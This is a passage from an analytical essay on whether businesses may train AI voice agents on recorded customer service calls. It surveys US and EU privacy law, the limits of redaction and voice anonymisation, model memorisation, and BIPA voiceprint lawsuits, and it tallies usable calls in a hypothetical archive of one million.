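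In *Florentino Javier v. Assurance Iq, LLC* (2022), an earlier stage of the case that later produced the capability test, the Ninth Circuit considered a man who agreed to a privacy policy after he had been recorded. A vendor's software recorded him as he filled in an online form about his medical history to get an insurance quote. He clicked a button agreeing to the insurance company's privacy policy only at the end. The trial judge had accepted this as retroactive consent, but the appeals court ruled that section 631 of CIPA requires consent beforehand. Judge Patrick Bumatay added that California contract law seems to let people approve something after the fact, but that he knew of no case that allowed this for an invasion of privacy.

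*Javier* concerned a website, and because the decision is unpublished, it doesn't bind other judges. If they follow it, a vendor that listened to a call without consent in 2022 could not cure the violation with a new policy in 2026, and training on the call might also break CIPA's rule against using what the vendor heard. The ruling matters much less to a business that recorded lawfully and now wants permission for a new use. The court also left open whether Javier had sued too late, which could be a problem for anyone suing over a 2022 call.

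A broad privacy policy can even hurt the company that wrote it. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated ConverseNow's policy as evidence against the company and did not suggest that Taylor had agreed to it. So a policy that callers haven't read may support a caller's claim against the vendor without showing that she consented.

### California's rule on new purposes

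California's privacy regulations deal with changes of purpose more directly. The version from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2026), that took effect on 1 January 2026 lets a business use personal information without consent for two kinds of purpose. The first is the purpose for which the business collected the information, if it matches what people reasonably expected. The second is another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. In either case, the business may use only as much information as is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

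People's reasonable expectations depend on their relationship with the business, the kind of information, how the business obtained it, how clearly the business explained its purposes, and whether people could tell that other companies were involved. On a service call, the last two factors often favour the caller because she usually hears one vague sentence and has no sign that a vendor is involved.

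To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the business must consider what people expected when it collected their information and how closely the new purpose is linked to those expectations. In the regulations' examples, the link is strong when a business uses information to repair errors in a service the customer asked for, and weak when it uses information from a cloud-storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition. The test resembles the European rule on compatible purposes.

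A shop that trains an agent to answer its own customers is somewhere between the two examples. It can argue that the agent serves the people who phone the shop, and that the state's privacy act recognises improving a business's own service as a business purpose. A vendor that uses the shop's calls to build an agent for hotels is much closer to the facial-recognition example.

If the new purpose is incompatible, the business must get consent, and posting a new notice is not enough. Silence does not count as consent, and neither does accepting broad terms of use that mix data processing with unrelated matters. The business also cannot bundle the incompatible use with the service so that people have to accept both. A vendor would therefore struggle to show that a caller consented to training merely by staying on the line.

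The regulations also partly address the objection that a phone notice would be too long. A business that collects information by phone may give the required notice orally, but the notice has to cover the purposes, how long the business will keep the information and where to find the full privacy policy. Telling callers only that the call is recorded doesn't meet this requirement. A business that told callers in 2022 where to find a policy describing AI training would have a much better case than one that posted the same policy and never mentioned it on the phone. But callers cannot sue over a breach of the purpose rule, so its effect depends on enforcement by California's regulators.

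### Figma's default setting

*Khan v. Figma* could have shown how a court would treat customers whose data a company began using by default. Raza Khan, a startup founder, sued the design software company Figma in November 2025, alleging that it trained AI on users' work and "never asked its customers for permission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025). He says this contradicted years of promises. Farley and Saladrigas report his claim that Figma changed its terms and then switched customers into a setting called "Content Training". Figma denies using customer data to train its models without explicit authorization, according to a Reuters report in LexisNexis' *Figma sued for allegedly misusing customer data for AI training*.

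No court has decided who is right. In May 2026 Judge Charles Breyer sent Khan's claims to arbitration, because Khan had accepted terms that let the arbitrator decide even whether the dispute belonged in arbitration (Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026)). Arbitration is usually private, so the public may never learn whether the default setting was lawful.

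Figma's customers had accounts and could look for the setting, but most people who phone a business have no setting to change and no terms to accept. This makes it harder for the business to claim that callers gave permission and to keep their complaints out of court.

### Three repairs for one caller

In a hypothetical case, a woman in California phoned a furniture shop in March 2022 about a broken leg on her new sofa. She heard that the shop might record the call "for quality". She had opened an online account to track the delivery and hasn't used it since. In 2026 the shop wants to train its own voice agent on old calls, and the vendor that stores them wants to use them to improve a product it sells to other companies.

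The simplest fix is to add a sentence about AI training to the shop's website. That would not change what the woman expected in 2022, and under *Douglas* she has no duty to look for it. If the shop applied the new policy to her call without telling her, it would be doing roughly what the FTC warned against in 2024. The sentence is still of some use in California, where a business must disclose even a compatible purpose. If training the shop's own agent is compatible, the new policy could provide that disclosure, but it would not provide the consent that the vendor probably needs.

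The shop could then email her about both projects and give her 45 days to opt out. Two federal rulings issued a week apart in March 2026 show how uncertain the effect of that email would be.

The first ruling favours companies. Tile, which makes tracking devices, emailed account holders that anyone who kept using its apps after a certain date accepted its new terms. One plaintiff found the email in a spam folder months later, and the other said she never saw it. The Ninth Circuit held both to the new terms because they had used the app after the deadline, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email* (2026). The judges added that a mass email won't always be enough notice. The decision is not binding precedent, and Goldman criticises the court for ignoring what the old terms said about how Tile could change them.

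The second ruling is closer to the shop's plan. Photobucket, an online photo storage service that most of its users had abandoned, emailed them in 2024 asking whether to keep or delete their accounts. Anyone who clicked through, even to delete an account, was shown new terms that let the company use their photos to extract biometric data for AI. Photobucket claimed the same right over the photos of users who didn't opt out within 45 days, though it says it has not used that right. Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed* reports that the plaintiffs complained their only choices were to accept AI training or have their photos deleted.

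A Colorado judge held that two people who had stopped using Photobucket by 2014 had not accepted its new terms by leaving their photos there. A third, Niki Hughes, was bound by the new terms although she had stopped logging in by 2011, partly because the 2006 terms advised her to check the website for changes. In his blog post *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, Eric Goldman says he cannot meaningfully distinguish her position from that of one of the others. The judge sent part of her case to arbitration and paused the rest of the lawsuit, but did not decide whether Photobucket may train AI on anyone's photos.

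The furniture shop's customer is most like the two users who weren't bound, since leaving an account unused is not continued use. If she had ordered a chair after receiving the email, the shop could cite the Tile decision, but only to show that she accepted new contract terms. California's regulations do not treat accepting general terms as consent to an incompatible use. The shop may not need consent to train its own agent, and the email would help show that it had told her and let her refuse. Her failure to answer would not be enough to cover training the vendor's product.

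The third repair is to ask her for consent. The shop could email two separate questions, one about its own agent and one about the vendor's product, each with an equally easy "yes" and "no". It could also ask when she next phones. A "yes" would meet the opt-in standard from the Gateway order and California's consent rules, provided she could later withdraw it. Olshan advises companies to get such consent before using personal data for AI training. If *Javier* is right, her consent now would not cure unlawful listening in 2022.

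The drawback is that most people ignore such messages. If the shop had 40,000 recordings, could match 24,000 of them to an email address and got a "yes" for 5% of those, it would have 1,200 left. That might be enough for an in-house agent, since Kaewtawee and colleagues started from about 1,000 calls, but it would be of little use to a vendor that wants millions. The people who agree may also be unusually satisfied customers, so their calls would include fewer of the angry complaints an agent most needs to learn to handle.

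### Callers whom the company cannot reach

If the woman had no account and was calling about a sofa in her mother's flat, the shop might have only the number she called from. That number could since have passed to someone else, or a whole household may share it. If she withheld it, the recording may contain nothing the shop could use to trace her. An email to account holders would at best reach her mother, who cannot consent to the use of her daughter's voice and words.

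Photobucket had a similar problem when a judge held that its arbitration clause did not bind a man who had no account but appeared in photos that Niki Hughes had uploaded. A vendor would usually have to rely on the shop to find the caller.

Removing personal details can make it harder to offer people a choice about old recordings, because a shop that has deleted names and phone numbers no longer knows whom to ask. To offer that choice, the shop has to contact people before it redacts the recordings, or keep a separate, protected index until they have had time to answer.

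The shop could still use an unreachable caller's recording if the law doesn't require her permission, which may be the case when the shop is training its own agent. Otherwise it would have to leave the recording out. For many businesses, that would be a smaller loss than it seems. A shop that takes 500 calls a day could play a fuller notice, offer callers a way to refuse and, if four in five accepted, collect 10,000 new recordings in 25 days. A vendor that has already trained its product on years of old calls can't start again as easily.

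## What remains of the caller after redaction and training

Some of a caller's information can remain after a company removes names from its recordings, or deletes the recordings and keeps only a trained model. Researchers have found that redaction software misses some details, that a voice can identify someone who never gives a name, and that models sometimes repeat parts of their training data. A company that can't reach its old callers may therefore be wrong to argue that it doesn't need to because nothing of them is left in what it uses. A caller's legal options depend on the law she uses. Federal judges have dismissed claims from people who discussed only ordinary matters on their calls, while an Illinois law protects a voiceprint regardless of what the caller discussed.

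### Taking personal details out of a call

Redaction usually starts from a transcript with a timestamp for each word. Software searches the text for names, places and similar details, replaces each with a placeholder, and uses the timestamps to cover the same words in the recording with a beep or silence. *EgoEMS* (2025), which presents recordings from emergency medical work, describes this process. Because the software searches only the transcript, any detail it misses there also stays audible in the recording.

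Names are among the most common errors in speech recognition. *Auto Review* (2025) examined 9,456 phone calls about patients' insurance benefits and found that insurance agents' names, reference numbers and group numbers needed the most correction. If a recogniser transcribes the surname Byrne as "burn", a redaction tool will probably leave it in as an ordinary word, and anyone who plays the recording will still hear the name. Redaction tools also miss details that were transcribed correctly. In an example from *PRvL* (2025), a model given "Here's what Jordan emailed on the 22nd" removed the date but left the name.

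*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) calculates the share of details caught as 1 − L/P, where P is the number of personal details in the original text and L is the number that remain as whole words after redaction. For calls, this measure can overstate how much the tool catches, because a misheard name is missing from the transcript but is still in the audio.

Redaction results vary a lot by tool and by kind of detail. *RedactOR* (2025) compared three tools for clinical data using a measure that gives no credit for partial removal. The best scored 89% overall and the worst 77%. Two caught every contact detail, but none scored above 87% on people's names. In a separate test on clinical audio, a second check for spoken details caught some names that the first had missed and improved the score for direct identifiers by about 12%.

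A redaction tool can also remove too much. According to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Microsoft's widely used Presidio missed 159 names in a set of tutoring transcripts, while 93% of the items it redacted as phone numbers were not personal details. Billing calls are also full of numbers, and a voice agent can't learn to explain a charge if the tool has deleted the amount.

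Suppose a company has one million calls with four personal details in each, and its software catches 98% of them. It misses 80,000 of the 4 million details. If the misses are random, about 78,000 calls, or nearly 8%, still contain at least one detail. If the software caught only 89%, the best overall score in *RedactOR*'s comparison, about 440,000 details would remain. Not every missed detail would expose someone, since a first name alone reveals much less than a full address. But even at 98%, a company with this many calls can't truthfully say that it has removed every caller's details.

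### A voice without a name

Even if redaction software removes every name and number, the recording still contains the caller's voice. Its pitch, accent and rhythm come partly from the shape of her throat and mouth and partly from habit. Software can turn a short sample into a voiceprint and compare it with others, as Nuance's does for Chase. Someone with another recording of her, perhaps from a video she posted, may therefore be able to identify her.

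Researchers test this by using software to judge whether two recordings come from the same person. The equal error rate is the software's error rate at the setting where it wrongly matches two different people as often as it fails to match recordings of the same person. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a 2024 competition to disguise voices, reports a rate of 4.6% for undisguised voices from audiobooks.

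The 36 systems in the competition replaced each speaker's voice with another while trying to keep the words and the emotion. The organisers wanted emotion preserved partly so that call centres could use outside companies to analyse their calls. The organisers assumed an attacker who has other recordings of each speaker and a copy of the disguising software. A phone company could easily have such recordings, since the same customer may have called it many times.

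*DP-VOXLET* (2026) reports that only six of the 36 systems pushed the error rate above 40%. The newer system it describes, which has a mathematical guarantee of privacy, reached 41.2% at best. But these rates depend on the attacker. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best teams in a follow-up contest cut the error rates by 25% to 44% compared with the standard attacker. A reduction of that size would lower a 40% error rate to between 22% and 30%. The 2026 competition uses a stronger attacker, so *LiveAnon* (2026) warns against comparing its error rates with those from 2024.

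Someone trying to identify a caller doesn't have to be certain from the voice alone, so an error rate of 30% may be less safe than it sounds. Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, also measured how often the right speaker appeared among the 50 most likely candidates. For the weakest system, this happened 45% of the time. With the strongest, an attacker did little better than guessing, but all the systems leaked some information about the speaker's identity. A shortlist of 50 is very useful to someone who also knows, for example, that the caller lives in Leeds and has just had a baby.

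Stronger disguises can damage the speech. *A 1000-hour EEG-EMG-audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (2026) disguised its participants' voices before release. This raised the equal error rate from 14% to 52%, about the level of chance, but it also raised the share of characters that a speech recogniser got wrong from 17.1% to 25.9%.

This is a problem for a vendor that wants to use calls to improve its speech recogniser, which needs natural speech. A business that only wants to know what customers ask can avoid the problem by deleting the audio and keeping redacted transcripts. Disguising the voice doesn't change the words, so even a perfectly disguised recording can still contain the caller's account number. *AegisVox* (2026) therefore tests separately whether spoken identifiers have been removed and whether software can still link the altered speech to the speaker.

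### What a trained model can repeat

A model can memorise parts of its training calls, even though it doesn't store them as files. Researchers first showed this in speech recognisers by planting made-up phrases in the training data. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) used random words in synthetic speech at four times normal speed, which a recogniser would struggle to transcribe unless it had memorised them. The paper scored the results by "exposure", which measures how much better the model does on a planted phrase than on similar phrases that weren't in its training data.

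Phrases that appeared only once in the 600-million-parameter recogniser's training data had an average exposure of 4.8, a logarithmic score that roughly means ranking in the best-recognised 4% of comparable phrases. When the researchers limited how strongly small groups of examples could change the model during training, they detected memorisation only once a phrase appeared four times. The test phrases were random words spoken at four times normal speed, which callers hardly ever produce, so the experiment shows more about what a recogniser can memorise than what it usually does. But a customer who phones every month about the same fault and spells out her address each time could easily pass four repetitions.

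*Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* (2024) tested whether a model would fill in spoken names that had been covered with noise. The researchers had kept names out of the fine-tuning data, so any correct name had to come from earlier training. They recovered some names, which suggests that fine-tuning a model on data without names doesn't necessarily remove what it learned before.

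More recently, *AudioTrace* (2026) tested whether an outsider could tell if a particular recording had been in the training data of three models that take in audio and answer in text. The outsider didn't know what questions or labels the developer had used with the recording. The paper's method beat adapted versions of older ones on all three models, and the leakage varied with how the developer had fine-tuned the model. The method doesn't reconstruct the recording, but the fact that a call to a domestic-violence hotline was in the training set would itself be sensitive.

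Much of a voice agent's knowledge comes from transcripts, so research on text models matters too. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models repeat more personal information word for word. The models repeated email addresses most often and phone numbers much less often.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) studied models that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. An attacker who held a redacted copy of the training text could recover 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of the removed details as one who could only prompt the model with the start of a passage. Most language models don't work this way, but the finding shows a risk in training on original transcripts and giving redacted copies to others. If a company redacts the transcripts before training, the model can repeat only the details the redaction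 software missed.

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that word-for-word repetition poses little risk when a text appears fewer than four times in the enormous collections used for general training. Developers usually go through those collections only a few times, so each example has little influence. The argument is fairly convincing when a vendor adds a million calls to a much larger collection, but less so when a business fine-tunes a model on a few thousand calls and goes over them repeatedly.

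A model can also produce a correct detail by guessing. If it continues "thank you for calling, my name is" with "Sarah", that does not show it memorized a call, because Sarah is a common name. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) says researchers must compare training passages with similar passages that the model never saw. Results from general text models may not carry over to voice agents. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of bots that complete set tasks, whose replies follow a tighter structure than free text.

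### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a European developer gains a lot if its model qualifies. In its December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To qualify, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. A regulator has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

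A developer therefore needs evidence that its model is anonymous. The board expects regulators to look at how the developer chose and reduced its data, how it limited memorisation during training, and how well the model withstood known attacks. If the developer can't document this, a regulator may conclude that the developer hasn't shown the model is anonymous.

A model that assigns each call one of 20 subjects, trained on redacted transcripts, would have a good chance of counting as anonymous. A vendor's language model fine-tuned on unredacted calls would need much more testing. The board gives one example of a model that can't be anonymous, a model tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. That would include a voice agent made to sound like a particular employee.

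Even if a model passes the test, its training still needed a legal basis. But the board also said that the GDPR doesn't apply to the later use of an unlawfully trained model if the model is truly anonymous. A company that never had permission might then keep its voice agent, although a regulator could still penalise it for the training.

### Calls that never happened

Some developers hope to avoid the problem by training on synthetic calls, which a model writes or speaks. Whether this works depends on where the calls come from. When Botnoi's team made up names and addresses for hired speakers to read, no customer was involved. If a developer fine-tunes a model on 50,000 real calls and uses it to generate a million new ones, the new calls may contain parts of the real ones.

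Changing names isn't enough, because people can also be recognised from what happened to them. A synthetic caller named Anna Smith might complain that the company cut off her electricity on the day of her husband's funeral, just as a real caller did. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) tests for this by planting personal information other than conventional identifiers such as names and addresses. It notes that removing identifiers reduces leakage from fine-tuned language models but doesn't necessarily end it, and that a model that rarely repeats text word for word may still reveal information when answering ordinary questions.

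Differential privacy offers stronger protection by mathematically limiting how much any one record can influence the model, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. The developer would have to decide whether a "record" is one call or all the calls from one caller. If each call were a separate record, a customer who phoned 30 times about the same dispute would be less well protected than one who phoned once.

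Even perfect synthetic calls don't settle the question of permission if a developer needed real calls to make them, because building the generator is itself a use of the recordings. A vendor that listened to the original calls without consent can't undo that by training on synthetic ones. Synthetic calls can protect callers from later exposure, and they help most if the developer bases them on recordings from people who agreed to this use.

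### Ordinary calls and federal courts

In an American federal court, a caller must show a concrete injury even if something of her remains in a vendor's data. In privacy cases, this usually means an injury close to intrusion upon seclusion.

In *Lien v. Talkdesk*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought intrusion was the best comparison. According to Verdin, a lawyer who defends companies in privacy cases, the judge noted that intrusion is a legal wrong only if a reasonable person would find it "highly offensive". Chhabria found the callers' phone numbers and shopping questions "simply not private or personal enough". Bloomberg Law's *Talkdesk Suit Over Recorded Help Calls Lacks Standing to Proceed* (2025) reports that he didn't let the callers amend their complaint, though they could file the suit again elsewhere.

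This approach considers each caller's conversation separately. A vendor could learn a lot from 100,000 questions about store hours without learning anything private from any one of them, so its training might be valuable without legally injuring anyone. A customer who gave her bank an account number, or told an insurer about an illness, has a stronger case. The judge in *Lisota* was more generous to callers because she focused on the secret listening.

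*Thele v. Google* failed at first for a related reason. The plaintiffs said Google had switched on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, and that Gemini could have learned financial, medical and other sensitive information about them. Judge Noel Wise dismissed their complaint in July 2026 because, Cahoy reports, they hadn't identified any personal data that Gemini actually accessed or used. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) adds that she saw no sign of such use in targeted advertisements, personalised suggestions or changes to their services. She gave them 21 days to try again, and they have since amended the complaint, according to Bleicher and Landis.

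*The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that decisions like these are incompatible with *Ambriz*, in which Google's ability to train on calls was enough for the suit to proceed. The paper relies mainly on *Popa v. Microsoft*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that routine website tracking caused no real harm. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that judges have since applied *Popa* widely, including to dismiss a suit against the ticket seller SeatGeek in May 2026.

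But the capability test decides only whether a vendor is an outsider. A caller who satisfies it must still show an injury before a federal court can hear her case, and she may fail if her conversation contained nothing private enough. The word "collapse" also seems premature, since federal judges kept applying the capability test to service calls after *Popa*.

If the injury is secret listening, redacting the caller's name three months later doesn't undo it. Redaction helps the vendor more against a caller who objects only to the training. She would have to show what a model trained on a nameless transcript did to her, and *Thele* suggests that describing what it could do won't be enough.

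### Illinois and the voiceprint

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) lists voiceprints among the identifiers it protects, so it applies equally to a caller asking about store hours and one discussing an illness. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing the purpose and how long it will keep the voiceprint, and must get a written release. Illinois's highest court ruled in 2019 that people can sue over a violation without proving further harm.

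Two Illinois residents, Carol Krupke and Jeanne Thomas, sued Walmart under this law on 4 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls* (2026). They allege that AI on Walmart's customer service line makes voiceprints that can identify callers in future. They say the notice told them only that Walmart might record the call and their voice for "business purposes, including fraud prevention", according to Robert's *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers' voice prints* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1622* reports similar allegations by another customer, Amber Smith, about three calls to local stores.

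Walmart's notice is unusual in mentioning the caller's voice, and its reference to fraud prevention at least suggests that voices may be matched. That might help the company considerably under a recording statute. It probably isn't enough under BIPA, which requires written notice and a written release, because a caller who stays on the line has not received the notice or given the release in writing. Neither suit appears to allege that Walmart trained a voice agent on the calls. A business that did could face the same claim if its training process made voiceprints, for instance to separate speakers or group calls by the same person.

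An ordinary recording isn't a voiceprint, but the courts haven't settled where the line between them is. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois woman sued over audio she had sent through Facebook and Messenger. Meta said it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston, who also decided *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, refused to end the case, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. She held that the law applies if a company could identify someone from the voice data, and there was evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts. In July 2026 she also refused to let Meta appeal immediately, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

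If other judges follow her, removing names from a transcript won't protect a business that keeps the audio next to its customer records. A business that holds only text is in a much better position. In an earlier case about photographs, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta because its numerical descriptions of faces couldn't identify anyone.

The damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. In November 2025, a judge let about 1.2 million users of Amazon's Alexa sue as a group over voiceprints, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025) reports. At $1,000 per person, damages would total about $1.2 billion.

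### Voices inside the model

Nine pending lawsuits in Chicago concern whether BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law, covers the training of voice AI. Journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed them in 2026 against Apple, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Their recordings were public, unlike service calls, but the suits raise the same question about what a model keeps of a speaker after training.

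Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" of Meta's audio models and can't be deleted the way database entries can. It asks the court to make Meta destroy the models or retrain them without the recordings. If a court accepted this argument, a vendor could no longer answer an Illinois caller's objection by saying it had deleted her recording and kept only the model.

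The defendants reply that the plaintiffs haven't shown that anyone used their recordings. Apple's lawyers say the complaint alleges only that the recordings are available online, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026). Tests like *AudioTrace*'s might eventually supply that evidence. A service caller may find it easier to prove use if she can show that she phoned a business whose vendor advertises that it learns from every call.

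She would still have to show that the vendor's model contains something that could identify her, and whether it does depends on the kind of model. A speech recogniser has to understand words whoever is speaking, so it has less need to retain a person's identity than a speech generator, which has to produce particular voices. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that a generator represents the speakers in its training data more directly than other speakers. Many generators can also imitate a voice they weren't trained on from a few seconds of audio, so a good imitation of a caller doesn't prove that she was in the training data.

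Retraining a large model to remove one person is expensive, so researchers are looking for cheaper methods. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes one that makes a speech generator use a different voice when asked to imitate a person on a "forget" list, while it continues to imitate everyone else. This would help a caller who is worried about fraudsters copying her voice. It wouldn't show that the model had lost everything it learned from her calls, and the company would need a sample of her voice to add her to the list.

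## What the rules require a holder of recordings to know about their origin

Whether a company may train a voice agent on a recorded call depends largely on facts that the recording doesn't contain. Two customers can make the same complaint about a late sofa, but the company may be allowed to use only one of the calls because the other customer phoned from a different state or heard a different notice. Anyone who holds or buys recordings therefore needs their provenance, the record of where each call came from and what permission came with it. Publishers and sellers of service call recordings often don't supply it, and the laws that require developers to describe their training data don't require most of it.

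### A record for every call

Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, asks whether an organization can show how a person's voice "entered, moved through and left its systems". For a service call, the rules on consent and purpose make seven facts important:

- What the notice said, word for word, when the business used that wording, and whether it played on this call. A company that can't prove what a caller heard may have to treat her as having heard nothing.
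- Where the caller was. The area code is only a rough guide, because people keep their mobile numbers when they move from Texas to California.
- Who recorded the call, and whose software was listening at the time. In California, an outside vendor may have needed the caller's consent to its own involvement.
- What the contract between the business and the vendor allowed on that date. According to Dialpad's *The AI Compliance Guide*, clients can use the company's AI without sharing their data, and Dialpad excludes some industries from training. The same vendor can therefore hold calls that it may train on and calls that it may not.
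- When the company first planned to train AI on its calls. In an American court, a caller has a better argument if the plan already existed when she phoned.
- Whether the caller objected or withdrew her consent, and which companies had copies by then.
- When the company must delete the recording, and under which rule. A Pennsylvania call recorded with only the employee's consent generally has to go within a year.

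Many companies would struggle to fill this in. Laurence Denny, the chief legal officer of 8x8, writes that most vendor contracts he has reviewed are older than the AI tools companies now use. He thinks rewriting the notice is easier than tracing a conversation through every vendor that handles it.

*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) proposes similar questions for anyone who publishes speech data, such as whether the speakers consented and whether they can later revoke that consent for certain uses. A datasheet describes a whole collection, which works if every speaker signed the same form. But an archive of service calls may span ten years and several notices, so a single "yes" to the consent question would be wrong for some callers.

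The company also has to keep a call's record with anything it makes from the call. *Call2Instruct* could pair one caller's question with an answer from somebody else's call, so a single training example may come from two conversations. When either caller objects, the company can find and remove the example only if it kept both call numbers with it through redaction.

### An archive of one million calls

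Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a furniture retailer holds one million recordings made on its own equipment. It wants to use them to train a voice agent to answer its phones. The vendor that stores the recordings also wants them, for a product it sells to other companies.

Of the calls, 40% came from California, 20% from Pennsylvania, 30% from Texas and 10% from France. The following shares are the same in all four places:

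- 70% of calls opened with a notice that the call might be recorded "for quality". Of these 700,000 calls, 300,000 are more than three years old.
- 10%, all from 2026, opened with a fuller notice. It asked callers to press 1 if they agreed to the retailer training its own voice agent on the call and 2 if they didn't, and they got help either way. Four in five pressed 1.
- For the other 20%, the log is missing and the retailer can't prove that any notice played. A quarter of these calls are less than a year old.

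On the broad reading, the retailer keeps every call it can show it recorded lawfully, unless the caller refused. The missing log doesn't matter in Texas, which requires only one party's consent, but it does in California, assuming the retailer needed the callers' consent. In Pennsylvania, the retailer can keep a call that has no log for a year if "training" in the state's exemption includes training AI. It can keep a French call only if the caller pressed 1, because European law rarely treats staying on the line as consent.

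On the narrow reading, the retailer keeps only the calls where someone pressed 1. The count applies this reading everywhere, including Texas.

Under the safeguards approach, the retailer keeps those calls, plus redacted transcripts of the quality-notice calls from the past three years if it can write to the caller and she doesn't object. If it can reach the callers behind 60% of those 400,000 calls, and they object to the use of 10% of the reachable calls, 216,000 remain. The retailer leaves out the calls without a log because it can't show what those callers had reason to expect.

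| Group of calls | In the archive | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "For quality", United States | 630,000 | 630,000 | 0 | 194,400 |
| "For quality", France | 70,000 | 0 | 0 | 21,600 |
| Fuller notice, caller pressed 1 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Fuller notice, caller pressed 2 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No log, Texas | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| No log, Pennsylvania, under a year old | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
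| No log, all others | 130,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for the retailer's own agent** | 1,000,000 | 780,000 | 80,000 | 296,000 |
| **Total for the vendor's product** | 1,000,000 | 762,000 | 0 | 0 |

The vendor can use 762,000 calls only under the strongest version of the broad reading, which lets it rely on whatever permission the retailer has. Even then, it can't use the 10,000 Pennsylvania calls, which only the business may use, or calls from the 8,000 French callers who agreed only to the retailer's own agent. Under the other two answers, it can't use any calls, because no caller heard about its product and the product has little to do with furniture. If the retailer asked the callers behind the 240,000 reachable calls for separate permission and got it for 5% of those calls, the vendor could use 12,000.

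The narrow reading leaves the retailer with 80,000 calls, which is 700,000 fewer than the broad one but still far more than Kaewtawee and colleagues used for their sales agent.

Some of these totals depend heavily on the assumptions. If the narrow reading applied only where recording law requires the caller's consent, 270,000 Texas calls would be added back, bringing the narrow total to 350,000. If the retailer could reach only 30% of its older callers, the safeguards total would fall from 296,000 to 188,000. If it found the missing log and learned that the quality notice had played every time, the broad total would rise by 110,000, but the narrow total wouldn't change.

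The most important assumption is probably that the retailer made the recordings itself. If a vendor had listened during the calls and reserved the right to train on them, the 280,000 California calls that opened with the quality notice would be in doubt even on the broad reading. The judge in *Busby* held that notices like this one didn't obtain consent for an unnamed vendor to record.

### Speakers who knew what they were agreeing to

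Speech researchers dealt with much of this problem decades ago by recruiting people to talk. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD*, the manual for a collection of phone calls from the early 1990s, describes about 2,430 conversations among more than 500 people. Most were paid volunteers, typically at $5 a call, and they gave written consent to the recording and use of their conversations. Texas Instruments, which ran the project, kept their signatures. Recording started only when the caller pressed 1, so the two strangers could chat first. Because the project numbered every speaker and conversation, its staff could in principle trace any recording back to a signed form.

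The Fisher collection, which the makers of the speech model Moshi later used, was much larger. *The Fisher Corpus* (Cieri, Miller and Walker, 2004) reports 16,454 calls in just over eleven months. The project told people who registered that it would collect their conversations for education, research and technology development, keep their identities confidential and pay them. A recruitment message, *Linguistic Study at LDC* (Miller, 2002), had given the same purposes. In slides about the project, Cieri and colleagues say that an ethics board audited the consortium's telephone studies every year.

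People who joined Fisher in 2003 could not have pictured a model like Moshi, but they knew that someone would build technology from their voices, and "technology development" fairly describes Moshi. A caller who hears "for quality" is not warned that the recording may be used to build technology.

Newer projects ask people to play customers. For *mu-bench* (2026), native speakers called an AI banking agent on their own phones, in their own surroundings, acting as frustrated, polite, indifferent or long-winded customers. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) contains 128.6 hours of role-played service calls by 156 people with 14 English accents, and is intended only for testing. Recordings like these give a developer realistic accents and line noise with very little doubt about permission, but they can't fully reproduce how people behave when they have a real problem, such as a lost bank card.

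### Real callers

Much less is on record about real service calls. In *CallCenterEN*, Dao, Chawla and colleagues (2025) published transcripts of 91,706 calls recorded around 2020. Two-thirds of them were about Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The recordings came from nine or ten companies that answer phones for other businesses, under deals originally made for commercial data collection.

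Dao and colleagues justify releasing the transcripts by citing "authorized partnerships" with the outsourcing companies and the removal of personal details. They don't say what the callers were told, or whether the businesses they phoned agreed to the release. They withheld the audio over concerns about biometric privacy, and their licence allows only non-commercial use.

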